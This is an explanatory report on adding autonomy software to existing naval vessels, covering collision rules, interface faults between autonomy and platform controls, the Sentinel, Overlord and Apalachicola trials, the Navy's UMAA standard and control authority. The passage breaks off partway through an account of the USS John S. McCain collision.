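# Adding autonomy to existing naval vessels: interface faults, coordination failures, new attack surface and integration testing

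## What it means to add autonomy to an existing vessel

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that can sail with nobody aboard. A navy can order one new, or it can convert an existing crewed ship by fitting sensors and a computer and connecting the computer to the steering and engines. According to Shephard Media's *Can retrofitted autonomy support cash-strapped navies?*, operators can then pilot the ship from a safe distance, or program it with objectives and leave it to avoid obstacles on the way.

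New vessels raise much the same engineering problem, because the firm that designs the hull is often not the firm that writes the software. Navies are also buying many of them. In September 2026, the US Navy awarded contracts for 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels, ten from each of three firms, at an average of $40 million per vessel (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, 2026). The Navy plans to move quickly by "leveraging mature, existing commercial solutions" (C4ISRNET, *US Navy selects companies for at sea MUSV prototype testing*, 2026).

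Here, an existing platform is a vessel whose hull, machinery and controls were designed before the autonomy software or independently of it. Its platform control system is the set of controllers that run the engines, steering, power and auxiliary machinery. The added autonomy software builds a picture of the surroundings, selects a course and speed, and sends commands to the platform control system. The interface between the two is the agreed set of messages, including what they mean, when they arrive and how each side signals a failure.

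### The collision rules

Crews and software both have to follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* lists the rules that govern a meeting of two vessels, which mainly cover three situations. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) (Rule 14). When they cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid passing ahead of it (Rule 15). When one vessel overtakes another, the overtaking vessel must keep clear (Rule 13). The vessel that must keep clear, called the give-way vessel, should act early and make a change large enough for the other to notice (Rule 16). The other, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movement. It may act if the give-way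 vessel does not, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone (Rule 17).

The exceptions in Rule 17 illustrate why programmers find the COLREGs hard. Newman (2006) pointed out that the rules exist to train and guide people and rely heavily on common sense, especially when several apply at once.

### One course change, with a crew and without

In an invented example, a 20-metre patrol boat is heading due east (090 degrees) at 12 knots. A cargo ship is off its starboard bow, on a bearing of 130 degrees, heading north at 10 knots. The range is decreasing and the bearing stays the same, which is a sign of a coming collision. This is a crossing situation, and the patrol boat must give way.

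On a crewed boat, a lookout sights the ship and reports it. The officer of the watch takes bearings, checks the radar and the chart, and orders a turn to 130 degrees, which will take the boat behind the ship. The helmsman repeats the order aloud and turns the wheel. A signal goes to the steering gear, where hydraulic rams push the rudder over. As the bow swings, the helmsman eases the rudder to avoid overshooting, then reports the boat steady on its new heading. The officer keeps watching until the cargo ship's bearing draws to the left. People check one another at nearly every step, mostly without thinking of it as checking.

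Ships have long used autopilots, which take over the helmsman's job of holding a heading while the officer still chooses it. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) notes that crews typically use an autopilot in open water and steer by hand in canals or close to another vessel. Autonomy software has to take over the officer's and the lookout's work as well.

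The chain on the converted boat begins with radar, cameras and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. Tracking software has to work out when a radar echo, a shape in a camera image and an AIS report belong to the same ship. It then combines successive observations into a track with a position, course and speed, and predicts how close the ship will come.

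Next the software selects what to do. One well-documented research system, MOOS-IvP, does this with a program called the helm, which runs several behaviours at once. A behaviour is a single autonomous activity, such as following waypoints, loitering or avoiding a collision. *Morpheus* (2022), on an underwater vehicle with the same helm, calls behaviours "self-contained mini-expert systems". Each active behaviour scores the possible headings and speeds, and a solver looks for the combination with the highest weighted total. Suppose the waypoint behaviour gives 100 points to 090 degrees, 60 to 130 and none to 180, while the collision behaviour gives none to 090 and 100 to each of the others. With equal weights, 130 degrees wins with 160 points, against 100 for either alternative. In trials reported in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), each boat solved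 this kind of problem four times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

The result leaves the autonomy software as a command message: steer 130 degrees at 12 knots. The platform control system receives it and works out a rudder angle, often with a rule of roughly this form:

rudder angle = K₁ × (ordered heading − actual heading) − K₂ × rate of turn

With K₁ at 0.5 and K₂ at 2 seconds, the boat begins its 40-degree turn with 20 degrees of rudder. By the time it passes 110 degrees, swinging at 3 degrees a second, the rule gives only 4 degrees of rudder, so the controller eases the rudder much as the helmsman did. The two constants suit one hull over one range of speeds. The last link is the actuator, the machine that produces the movement, which on this boat is the hydraulic steering gear. The small catamaran that Mahesh and colleagues tested had no rudder. Its guidance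 software produced the same two quantities, a desired speed and a heading, and a lower-level controller turned them into speeds for the left and right thrusters.

The division into layers dates back to at least 2005, when the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* separated sensing and perception from planning and decision, with a further system to monitor the vehicle's health. Many research craft divide the layers between two physical computers. On the boats in *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024), a "front seat" computer controls the thrusters, GPS and compass, and the autonomy programs communicate with it.

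Designers can choose where to divide control between the autonomy software and the vessel's platform control system. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), a set of standard interface definitions, allows this division at several levels. The slides in Wilhelm (2023), *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, list messages for a waypoint, a vector, the rudder and the engine, most of them in pairs, with one message to command and another to report status. Autonomy software that sends a heading can leave the details of the hull to the platform control system, but software that sends rudder angles must account for how the particular boat turns.

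### Three ways of control

Under direct remote control, a person on shore or on another ship does the officer's job, and sometimes the helmsman's, over a radio link. The onboard software has to make few decisions, but the operator sees only what the cameras and the link provide, with a delay.

In waypoint following, the operator supplies a list of positions and the vessel steers from each to the next, correcting for wind and current. This takes little information beyond position and heading. A vessel that does nothing else will not steer around an anchored ship in its path.

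With autonomous choice of manoeuvre, the operator sets a task and limits, and the software selects headings and speeds in response to sensor data. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI software carries out first on-water 'swarming test' in Taiwan mission* gives a recent example, based on the companies' own account. Hivemind, autonomy software from the US firm Shield AI, directed two types of drone boat off Taiwan and planned their path from radar, camera and ship-tracking data instead of following a pre-set route.

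Most vessels combine these modes. An operator may drive the boat out of harbour by remote control, give it a list of waypoints at the breakwater, and allow it to leave that route when another vessel comes too close. A vessel described as "autonomous" in a trial report may therefore have made many of its own decisions or only a few, and this can vary within a single voyage.

### Programmed and learned components

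A programmed component follows rules that people wrote, such as "if the contact is on the starboard side and closing, treat it as a crossing." An engineer can read such a rule and challenge it. A learned component follows an input-output rule that a computer fitted to data or to simulated trials. That rule consists of a large set of numbers, so engineers mostly find out what it does by running it.

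Judging from published designs, much fielded naval autonomy appears to be largely programmed, with learning concentrated in perception. Johns Hopkins APL's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel Perception* describes a typical use of learning. The laboratory collected images of ships at many angles and ranges and in many conditions, then trained a system to recognise them, because the collision rules depend on the type of vessel. The manoeuvres seem to be selected from a set of predefined commands. A Navy official quoted by DefenseScoop said the service's uncrewed ships had demonstrated "pause, resume, vector, hover, loiter, station keeping, transit, towing, drift". Vector, hover, drift and station keeping also appear as named messages in Wilhelm's slides. This evidence is not conclusive, since a learned component could carry out any of these commands.

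*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule-based versions of the COLREGs have traditionally dominated autonomous navigation at sea. It adds that few studies have moved learned steering from simulation to real surface vessels, most of them in small or sheltered settings. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) still describes training agents to follow the traffic rules as challenging, and its own experiments involve only two vessels on open sea.

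*Sim2Sea* is also the best evidence that this is changing. It trained a steering program entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and gets a numerical reward for good outcomes. The program then steered a 17-ton uncrewed vessel in congested real waters without further training, which the team believes is a first at that size. The learned program only picks one of eighteen headings. A hand-written geometric rule removes unsafe headings during training, and conventional controllers in the simulator turn the chosen heading into motion. The vessel was not a navy's, and one successful transfer does not show how often such transfers succeed.

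Commercial naval products are harder to classify. Shield AI markets Hivemind as an "AI pilot", which could mean a learned planner, a programmed planner fed by learned perception, or a mixture.

### Three kinds of integration

News reports often use "autonomous vessel" for three arrangements that fail in different ways.

One case is the converted crewed ship. *Australia progresses autonomous patrol boat project* (Rahmat, 2024) describes the best-documented naval example, Sentinel, a retired Australian patrol boat. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* covers a more recent conversion, a 368-ton former US Navy support vessel that, according to the companies, ran for about three and a half hours near Long Beach. It combined navigation software from the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai with a mission platform from the American firm Anduril,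 so the engineers had to fit two software products to each other as well as to the ship. Converted ships also inherit machinery designed for a crew. An alarm may sound only on the bridge. The stoker who used to notice an odd vibration and slow the engine is gone, and there may be no record that this was part of the job.

A purpose-built craft running another firm's autonomy starts out in a better position than a converted one, because its designers expected digital commands. Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026), a company press release, reports that two Kraken boats searched an area together under Hivemind off Portsmouth. The US Navy's small Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft is another example, and US Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) mentions both government and industry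 autonomy for it. The software firm still did not design the hull, and according to Wilhelm's slides, even the Navy's standard interface is not "plug and play". The American shipbuilder HII tested its ROMULUS boat with a combination of its own autonomy software and Shield AI's, according to Singsit (2025), in *HII and Shield AI trial AI-enabled USV in Virginia Beach*, while Seapower Magazine's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026) describes a related boat running HII's own Odyssey system. When one firm is responsible for both sides of the interface, its engineers can settle disagreements in-house.

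Autonomy can also be limited to advising a crew that is still aboard. *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (Menges and Rasheed, 2024), a civilian study, grades digital twins, which are computer models of a real vessel that sensor data can keep current. At level 4 the model recommends an action. At level 5 it closes the control loop by sending commands to the vessel itself. An officer can refuse bad advice if there is time and the officer has not got used to accepting it. A good record as an adviser is therefore weak evidence that the same software would be safe controlling the vessel directly.

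### Four kinds of failure

Put the invented patrol boat, now converted, back in front of the cargo ship.

In a component fault, one part fails to do its own job. For example, the autonomy software orders 130 degrees and the platform control system commands 20 degrees of rudder, but the rudder does not move because the hydraulic pump has seized. Replacing the pump fixes the fault. Learned components can also have such faults, for instance when the camera software labels the cargo ship as coastline.

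An interface fault occurs when each part works as designed but the parts interpret a message differently. For example, the autonomy software might send a heading of 130 degrees, measured from true north, to a platform control system designed to receive magnetic headings. Where magnetic north lies 12 degrees east of true north, the boat would settle on 142 degrees true, and inspecting the two systems separately would find nothing broken.

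A coordination failure occurs when each vessel makes a reasonable choice but the combination is dangerous. The patrol boat turns right to pass behind the cargo ship. At the same moment, a sister boat half a mile to the south turns left to avoid a fishing vessel. Each boat planned around the other's last reported course, and they are now closing on each other.

An attack differs because somebody intends the result. For example, an attacker on shore might transmit AIS reports for a ship that does not exist, placing it so that the patrol boat's collision avoidance steers the boat towards a shoal. All the equipment aboard may be working normally when this happens. Sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real is called spoofing.

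These categories group failures by cause, and causes can combine. For example, an attacker may get in through an interface that accepts commands from any sender. Records from sea tend to group failures by symptom instead. Shephard Media reports that in one US Navy exercise a cautious crew intervened 157 times, about once every 28 hours. More than two-thirds of the interventions were unrelated to autonomy and came from trouble with communications equipment or from operator convenience. Of the remaining 48, the programme manager attributed 11 to hull, mechanical and electrical problems and 17 to sensing and perception. A mix-up between true and magnetic north could be recorded in such a tally as a steering problem or as an operator's correction, depending on who noticed it first.

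## How commands and signals are misread between autonomy software and ship

In the mix-up between true and magnetic north, each system met its own specification and the boat still sailed the wrong way. Interface faults like this come from points the suppliers' agreement leaves open, or from two separate documents that nobody compared. If both suppliers had agreed in writing to use true headings and one then sent magnetic ones, its product would be faulty, and testing that product alone would show this. Interface faults can involve a message's format, meaning or timing, the range of commands the ship can carry out, or the way each side reports its own health.

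### Format and meaning

Much of a ship's equipment exchanges short lines of text with the values in a fixed order. ManualsLib's *RMC-Recommended Minimum Specific GNSS Data* describes the line a satellite-navigation receiver sends, which gives latitude as degrees followed directly by minutes, so 31 degrees 50 minutes becomes 3150.00. A programmer who reads this as decimal degrees gets 31.50, which is 31 degrees 30 minutes, and the vessel appears 20 nautical miles from its real position. Engineers usually catch an error of that size at the dock. But the same mistake produces an error of only 2 nautical miles at 31 degrees 5 minutes and none at exactly 31 degrees, so the chance of catching it depends partly on the dock's location.

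Misread messages are harder to notice, because the message arrives intact and the number looks plausible. Mismatched units are one cause. LSTS's *Guidance Messages*, part of an open protocol for marine robots, defines a heading order as an angle in radians from true north. If the autonomy software sends 130, meaning degrees, a receiver that subtracts whole turns gets 4.34 radians, and the boat steers 248 degrees without any error message.

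The reference direction matters as much as the unit. One common ship message carries the true and the magnetic heading side by side, as Simrad's manual for its MS70 sonar shows, so a programmer only has to pick the wrong field. Suppose this happens to an order of 090 degrees where the variation, the angle between true and magnetic north, is 11 degrees east. The boat settles on 101 degrees true, and its distance from the intended track grows with the distance it sails:

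distance off track = distance sailed × sin(variation)

After one nautical mile (1,852 m), the boat would be about 353 m off track (1,852 × 0.191). That error may not matter in open water, but it would put the boat outside many dredged channels.

A sea trial can easily miss this fault. When a vessel follows waypoints, its software compares the GPS position with the planned line and steers back towards it, so it corrects for most of an 11-degree heading error, much as it would for a steady cross-current. The error reappears in full when the collision-avoidance behaviour orders a heading directly. Where magnetic variation is close to zero, no steering test will reveal the fault.

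Software can also misread a ship's speed. A ship making 10 knots through the water against a 3-knot current covers only 7 knots over the ground. The "own ship data" message in a manual on ManualsOnline therefore has separate fields for the speed, how the ship measured it, and the unit, which can be knots, kilometres per hour or statute miles per hour. Software that reads only the first field will interpret the speed correctly only until somebody changes the measurement method or the unit.

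Speed orders and thrust orders are also easy to confuse. If the autonomy software orders a speed, the ship's controller adjusts the engines until the vessel reaches it. If the software orders a thrust, the controller holds that thrust constant, and the speed varies with wind, waves, load and weed on the hull. As a rough rule, water resistance on a hull grows with the square of speed, so half thrust gives about 71 per cent of full speed. A 25-knot boat would therefore make nearly 18 knots at half thrust, while a programmer who assumed that half thrust meant half speed would expect 12.5.

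Published figures can differ even for fixed facts about a hull. For Sentinel, the converted Australian patrol boat, Rahmat gives a hull draught of 2.2 m, while Baird Maritime's *Sentinel* gives a draught of 2.7 m. The smaller figure may leave out the propellers. Software that keeps a vessel clear of shoals needs the larger one.

### Timing

The ship's controllers may receive a correct order too late. Delay builds up as the camera captures an image, the tracking software processes it, the command queues on the network, and the platform control system waits for its next cycle. If these delays total 1.5 seconds, a ship making 20 knots (10.3 m/s) travels about 15 m before the control system acts. If another vessel is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap closes by about 31 m in that time.

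Delay also makes turns less accurate. If a boat is turning at 3 degrees a second and its heading measurement is 1.5 seconds old, it has already turned 4.5 degrees past the measured heading. The controller eases the rudder late, the bow overshoots, and the next correction is late as well, so in a bad case the boat weaves.

A delay can cause problems even when both suppliers have met their specifications. A controller that takes a second to respond is adequate for a helmsman, who adapts within a few minutes, but the autonomy team may have tuned its software on a simulated boat that responded at once. Engineers can allow for a steady delay if every message carries the time of its measurement and the two computers' clocks agree. A delay that varies with network traffic is harder to allow for.

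The autonomy and ship teams must also agree on what a gap in orders means. If heading orders stop arriving, the platform control system could hold the last order, slow down or raise an alarm. If the autonomy software stops sending orders when the course is already correct, but the ship's control system treats two seconds without an order as a failure, the vessel can stop for no apparent reason. Which command source should then take over is a question of control authority.

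### Limits and health

A diesel boat with its engines in gear has a minimum forward speed, perhaps 5 knots. If the autonomy software orders 3 knots to let a cargo ship pass, the platform control system has to reject the order or substitute 5. Suppose it substitutes 5 but replies only that it has accepted the order. After five minutes, the boat is about 300 m further ahead, towards the cargo ship, than the autonomy software predicted.

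The remedy is for the ship to report its limits to the autonomy software. SAE International's *AS6111 JAUS Unmanned Maritime Vehicle Service Set*, a standard for uncrewed craft, has a service that reports a vessel's mobility limits and geometry. The limits must be current, because a boat with an overheating engine has different limits from those in its handbook. Some engines also have a range of shaft speeds that operators must pass through quickly because of vibration. A plate beside the throttle shows crews this range, but someone has to enter it into the software.

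Health reporting shows the receiver whether to trust a value. In the own-ship-data message, a single letter marks the heading as valid or invalid. In another heading message, described in ManualsLib's manual, the equivalent letter has five values: autonomous, estimated, manual input, simulator and not valid. ("Autonomous" here describes the compass, not who is steering.) Suppose a check written for the first message rejects a heading only when the flag is V for invalid. If a programmer reused it on the second message, it would still reject invalid headings, but it would accept one that somebody had typed in by hand or one from a simulator left connected after a test.

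### What the crew supplied without an interface

The stoker who noticed an odd vibration was supplying information that no interface carried. An engineer does the same on hearing a cooling pump change pitch and asking the bridge to slow down. The ship's drawings don't include these observations as signals, so a team that converts every documented signal will still leave them out.

Replacing that engineer requires a sensor that detects the trouble, a message that reports it, and a rule for how the vessel should respond. Experience suggests that navies underestimate this. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes an earlier attempt to use automation to cut crews on ordinary warships, which still had people aboard to notice faults. When the automated systems failed to work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy ended up putting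 more sailors back aboard.

### Sentinel

Sentinel is the best public example of how much a conversion has to change. Austal, the Australian shipbuilder that had built all 14 Armidale-class patrol boats, made an unsolicited offer to convert one as the navy retired them. It received the former HMAS Maitland in June 2022. The boat is 57 m long, displaces about 300 tonnes, and has two diesel engines and a top speed of about 25 knots. Its guns were removed, and it was renamed Sentinel and used for the Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial.

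According to the Australian Naval Institute, the team modified the navigation, communications, bilge, CCTV and electrical systems. The team probably modified the bilge and CCTV systems because a crew walks round a ship looking for water and smoke, and an empty ship needs another way to find them. Baird Maritime lists the project's aims as including sustained running of machinery without crew intervention, fuel management and a route to certification.

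Rahmat describes two programs with an interface between them. GAMA, from the Australian firm Greenroom Robotics, runs on a computer on the bridge. It combines radar, camera and AIS data and handles navigation, remote control and mission planning. MARINELINK, Austal's own monitoring, alarm and control system, monitors and controls the machinery, and has been used on other naval and commercial vessels for more than 20 years. Austal modified it to send GAMA data such as temperature anomalies and fuel injection rates, which GAMA uses to adjust engine revolutions and speed. These messages replace some of what an engineer used to report by telephone, but there may still be no message for a failing pump that has not yet caused a rise in temperature.

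Austal had an unusual advantage because it had designed the hull, built it and written the machinery software. A navy would find each of these changes harder on a ship whose builder has closed or whose control-system supplier will not release its code. Sentinel shows that GAMA can run a vessel after a shipyard has altered five of the vessel's systems and rewritten part of a sixth. That is weaker than the claim in Ocean News & Technology's *Autonomy in Action*, a supplier's text, that GAMA "integrates with any vessel".

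Sea trials began in October 2023. The acceptance trials of March and April 2024 covered manoeuvres, station keeping, collision avoidance, contact detection, radar tuning and how the vessel moved. The endurance trial followed from 16 to 19 April, along the coast of Western Australia from Cape Naturaliste to Bluff Point, north of Geraldton, and back. Greenroom had first run the route on a simulated copy of the boat. *Greenroom Robotics*, a feature in Unmanned Systems Technology that the firm itself wrote, reports that the boat travelled 705 nautical miles, made nearly 150 avoidance manoeuvres and was under autonomous control for 95 per cent of the voyage. It also says that the people aboard "did not need to intervene".

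If the software handled 95 per cent of the voyage, the remainder was about 35 nautical miles by distance or, over four full days, nearly five hours by time. Greenroom does not specify which it measured. The figure is consistent with the statement that the crew did not need to intervene if "intervene" means only an unplanned takeover and the crew had always planned to steer certain stretches, such as leaving and entering harbour. It is also consistent if an operator steered remotely for part of the way, since the trials included remote control. It is less consistent if the crew took over at sea because a manoeuvre looked late and someone later decided that this had not been strictly necessary. A log of when and why control changed, and who changed it, would show which explanation is right, but Greenroom's account does not include one.

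"Intervention" can also refer to steering alone. A contractor's crew was aboard in case of trouble, and the accounts do not cover whether anybody checked the engine room, cleared a filter or reset an alarm during those four days. The published figures therefore do not show whether the machinery ran unattended.

The boat made about one avoidance manoeuvre every 5 nautical miles, so sensing, decision and steering worked together many times. This is evidence that the main heading and speed messages meant the same thing to the autonomy software and the boat. However, the count does not separate necessary turns from turns away from false echoes. The distance covered also implies an average speed of only about 7 knots over four full days. At that speed the boat travels less than 6 m during a 1.5-second delay, so the voyage was a mild test of timing for a boat that can do 25 knots.

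### Overlord and Apalachicola

The US Navy's nearest equivalent is Ghost Fleet Overlord, a Pentagon programme that converted two commercial fast supply vessels, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-buying command. The first, Ranger, sailed more than 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California in 2020, with 97 per cent in autonomous mode, according to a Pentagon spokesman quoted in *Ghost Fleet ship transits Panama Canal* (Marine Industry News). The second, Nomad, followed in 2021 and covered 4,421 miles, with 98 per cent in autonomous mode, according to *Navy's Second 'Ghost Fleet' Unmanned Ship Makes Long-Range Transit* (Schuler, 2021).

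According to the Overlord record, both ships went through the Panama Canal in manual mode, so the crews had planned at least some of the manual steering. The two per cent of Nomad's voyage steered manually is about 88 nautical miles, and the canal accounts for about 44 of them. Harbours could account for the rest.

Nomad's voyage tested more interfaces than Sentinel's. Sailors commanded Nomad from a centre ashore, and DefenseMirror's *NOMAD Unmanned Surface Vessel of U.S. Navy Transits Panama Canal* reports that the trip examined how the government's command and communication systems worked with the vendor's autonomy and with the ship's machinery. This involved three parties, each with its own set of documents. Public accounts contain little about the faults they found beyond the Chief of Naval Operations' mention of few reliability problems on the first transit.

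The Navy also had no standard for judging the results. GAO found that it had accepted two Overlord ships and ordered two more without setting criteria for when a prototype was ready for the next phase. The Navy had not specified in advance whether 98 per cent was high enough, or what should count as a failure in the remaining 2 per cent.

USNS Apalachicola, a large catamaran transport and the thirteenth of its class, is a different kind of case because its autonomy was installed while Austal USA was still building the ship. Austal USA's *Future USNS Apalachicola EPF 13 Completes Acceptance Trials* lists a perception suite, an autonomy controller, an autonomous machinery control system and machinery changes to improve reliability. The split between a navigation program and a machinery program resembles Sentinel's. NAVSEA's *The future USNS Apalachicola Achieves Milestones with Acceptance Trials*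 (2022) reports that the ship spent about 85 per cent of its time at sea in autonomous mode on a voyage from Mobile to Miami through busy coastal waters.

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the ships, because the Overlord figures are shares of distance and Apalachicola's is a share of time. Crowded coastal water also gives a crew more reasons to take the wheel than open ocean does. Apalachicola was not yet in the fleet, so the shipyard could alter its wiring and machinery under the construction contract before the Navy took delivery. This calls for caution about the programme manager's conclusion that the trials had validated extending uncrewed concepts to the existing fleet. The trial is good evidence for adding autonomy to an existing design, but weaker evidence for adding it to a ship with fifteen years of undocumented repairs.

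### The Navy's standard interface

All these projects joined particular software to a particular ship. Wilhelm's slides describe this as normal practice, with engineers developing a specific solution for each combination of vehicle, payload and operator's control system. Five vehicles, four payloads and three control systems could require 60 integrations. If all 12 products use one standard interface, each needs only a single connection to it.

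This is the idea behind the Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA). In 2018, a Navy program office set up a team to write it, according to Seapower's *Navy Requests Information for Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture*. UMAA covers only what is aboard the vehicle, including direct cooperation between vehicles. A separate initiative covers the operator's control system.

The basic unit of UMAA is the service, which PEO USC's Navy slides, *Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA)* (2020), define by its messages and function. Software that performs a service is a provider, and software that uses it is a consumer. The services fall into eight groups, including manoeuvre, engineering, situational awareness and communications. Version 5.2.1 of UMAA contained more than 580 messages, according to Weathergage Tech's *UMAA Compliance with less effort and cost* (2023).

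The messages travel over a shared data bus that uses the existing Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. A program publishes messages on a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. In an example from RTI, a company that sells DDS software, a navigation program publishes the vessel's position, velocity and speed, and an autopilot subscribes to them. Another program publishes a "global vector" command, and the autopilot acts on it and publishes its status in return. UMAA also prescribes a handshake, called flow control, that the two programs use to track each command.

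Conformance shows that a product exchanges the right messages in the right sequence for its claimed services. UMAA removes most format faults, because both sides generate their code from the same definitions, and it also removes many ambiguities in meaning. For example, the speed report in RTI's sample code has a field named speedThroughWater, which is unlikely to be mistaken for speed over the ground.

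### Does a standard interface solve integration?

Captain Pete Small, who then managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, was optimistic. He said in a briefing reported on vLex that updating older platforms with new autonomy code can be arduous, and that UMAA was the remedy. In Defense.info's *Working on the Autonomy Part of Maritime Remotes*, he compared autonomy to a destroyer's combat system, which the Navy upgrades repeatedly while the ship stays much the same. Some premises of this argument are sounder than others.

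The Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) standard helps only if both the autonomy software and the ship use it. In 2022, GAO found that the Overlord ships, the Navy's Sea Hunter and Seahawk prototypes and its largest undersea vehicle did not conform to UMAA, and warned of costly retrofits. Ships built before the standard existed need an adapter that translates between UMAA and their old machinery controls. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* presents one for small craft with open-source controllers. Misreadings can still occur in the adapter, because its programmer must decide whether the old system's "speed" means knots or throttle.

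A related problem is that two suppliers can both conform to the standard but build to different versions of it. According to Wilhelm, the Navy aimed to issue restricted releases every four months, with public releases coming later, and by 2022 it was making it harder to approve changes that break older software.

The argument also assumes that the standard covers everything the two sides must agree on, but it leaves gaps, most clearly in timing. DDS lets engineers set "quality of service", which covers how often a message must arrive, how long it stays valid and whether the sender repeats a lost one. RTI notes that UMAA does not specify these settings, with one exception for large sets of data. Under DDS rules, a subscriber that requires guaranteed delivery will not connect to a publisher that offers only best effort, so two products that fully conform to UMAA could share a network and exchange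 nothing. That failure is easy to notice. It is more dangerous if the products connect but are built to different limits on how old a heading may be.

Both teams also have to interpret the interface definitions the same way. RTI says that its sample follows its own interpretation of the Navy's component definitions, and every other supplier is relying on its own interpretation too. In RTI's anchor example, the autonomy program treats the anchor as raised, and the vessel as ready to go, when the length of chain let out is zero. If a particular ship's chain sensor also sends zero when it loses power, the vessel could set off with its anchor on the seabed, even though every message conformed to the definitions.

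The last premise is that a vessel behaves well if its messages are correct. The Navy itself does not claim this. Wilhelm's slides state that full interoperability needs system engineering beyond UMAA's scope, and NAVSEA's 2022 slides on its planned software pipeline list compliance, performance and certification testing as separate items. SAE International's *AS6513B Unmanned Systems (UxS) Control Segment (UCS) Architecture* (2022), a related standard for operators' control systems, is narrower still. Its assessors judge conformance from the product's description, which includes test records. These documents do not show how a 300-tonne hull responds to a heading order in a following sea.

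Much of Small's argument still holds. A standard makes the second and third integrations cheaper than the first, and it lets engineers work on timing, limits and machinery instead of the order of fields in a message. But the claim that a standard solves integration is wrong, and a programme that budgets on that basis will run out of money at about the point where the harder faults begin to appear. The Navy's early spending suggests that this risk is real. Of roughly $1.9 billion for uncrewed maritime systems since 2015, GAO counted $293 million in requests for the digital infrastructure. That share was low because officials found it easier to win support for ships.

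### Converting a known hull or building a new one

The best argument for converting an existing vessel is that engineers already know how it behaves. A patrol boat with years of service has a known turning circle, fuel consumption and weaknesses, so when it behaves oddly under autonomy, engineers can suspect the new parts first. Austal's project manager also told Rahmat that engineers learn far more from a real vessel than from a simulation or a paper exercise. The hull is also available now, and Austal had Sentinel at sea about sixteen months after receiving it.

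New construction has been slow by comparison, at least in the US Navy. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy had fixed the requirements for its large uncrewed surface vessel early and developed it linearly, and that the programme had the kind of problems that lead to long delays and outdated products. Overlord was supposed to inform that vessel. Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs* reports that the Navy has since decided to merge the programme with its medium-sized one. A conversion lets engineers learn what they need before anyone freezes a design.

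An existing ship's hull is familiar, but its machinery was designed for daily human attention, and the person who knew why the port generator needs a second attempt to start may have retired. Keeping an old engine room running with nobody in it can cost more than was saved by buying an existing ship. A new vessel can have duplicate pumps, sensors on every bearing and a control system that reports its limits, all of which are much cheaper to include in a design than to add to a finished ship. It can also omit bunks, galleys and air conditioning, unless it is optionally crewed.

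Conversion seems clearly better for learning, which was the purpose of both Sentinel and Overlord. For a fleet of dozens, the balance probably shifts towards new vessels of a proven design with autonomy fitted during construction, as on Apalachicola, because engineers then solve each interface problem once and reuse the solution. A converted fleet would get the same benefit only if its ships were still alike, and sister ships become different over twenty years of separate refits. No public account gives the full cost of Sentinel's conversion or of keeping an Overlord ship running for a year, so we can only guess which approach is cheaper.

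Purchasing arrangements may matter as much as the age of the hull. Under the Navy's new "marketplace" for medium vessels, described in The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, the developer must deliver a working product before the Navy commits research money. One company is then responsible for both sides of the interface and has a reason to find faults such as a misread magnetic heading before the Navy does. But the Navy may learn less about how the company fixed them, and it will need that knowledge if it later wants to install another company's software.

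## Who has control of the vessel

Suppose the autonomy software on the converted patrol boat orders a heading of 130 degrees in the same second that an operator ashore orders 090. The platform control system can read both messages, so it needs a rule for which one to follow.

That rule assigns control authority, the right of one source (the crew, a remote operator or the autonomy software) to have its commands obeyed at a given moment. Many more sources can physically send commands. Any device with a working link and the correct message format can order a heading, including a console somebody forgot to switch off or an attacker's transmitter.

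On a crewed bridge, the person with the authority to control the vessel is usually the person able to do so, because everyone can see who is at the wheel. When a vessel has several sets of controls, one person can have the authority while another has the ability. L3Harris (2023), an American defence company, advertises crewed, remote and autonomous operation on a single vessel. Its ASView system, which it developed partly for converting crewed vessels, includes an onboard vessel interface, an operator's screen and a portable remote controller.

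### The USS John S. McCain collision

Confusion over who controls a vessel predates naval autonomy. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. One helmsman controlled both the steering and the engines. To lighten his work, the commanding officer ordered the crew to move engine control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm.

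While transferring throttle control to the lee helm, someone accidentally transferred steering there too. Professional Mariner, quoting the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the steering transfer at 05:20:39. The rudder went from 3 degrees starboard to zero, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman believed the steering had failed.

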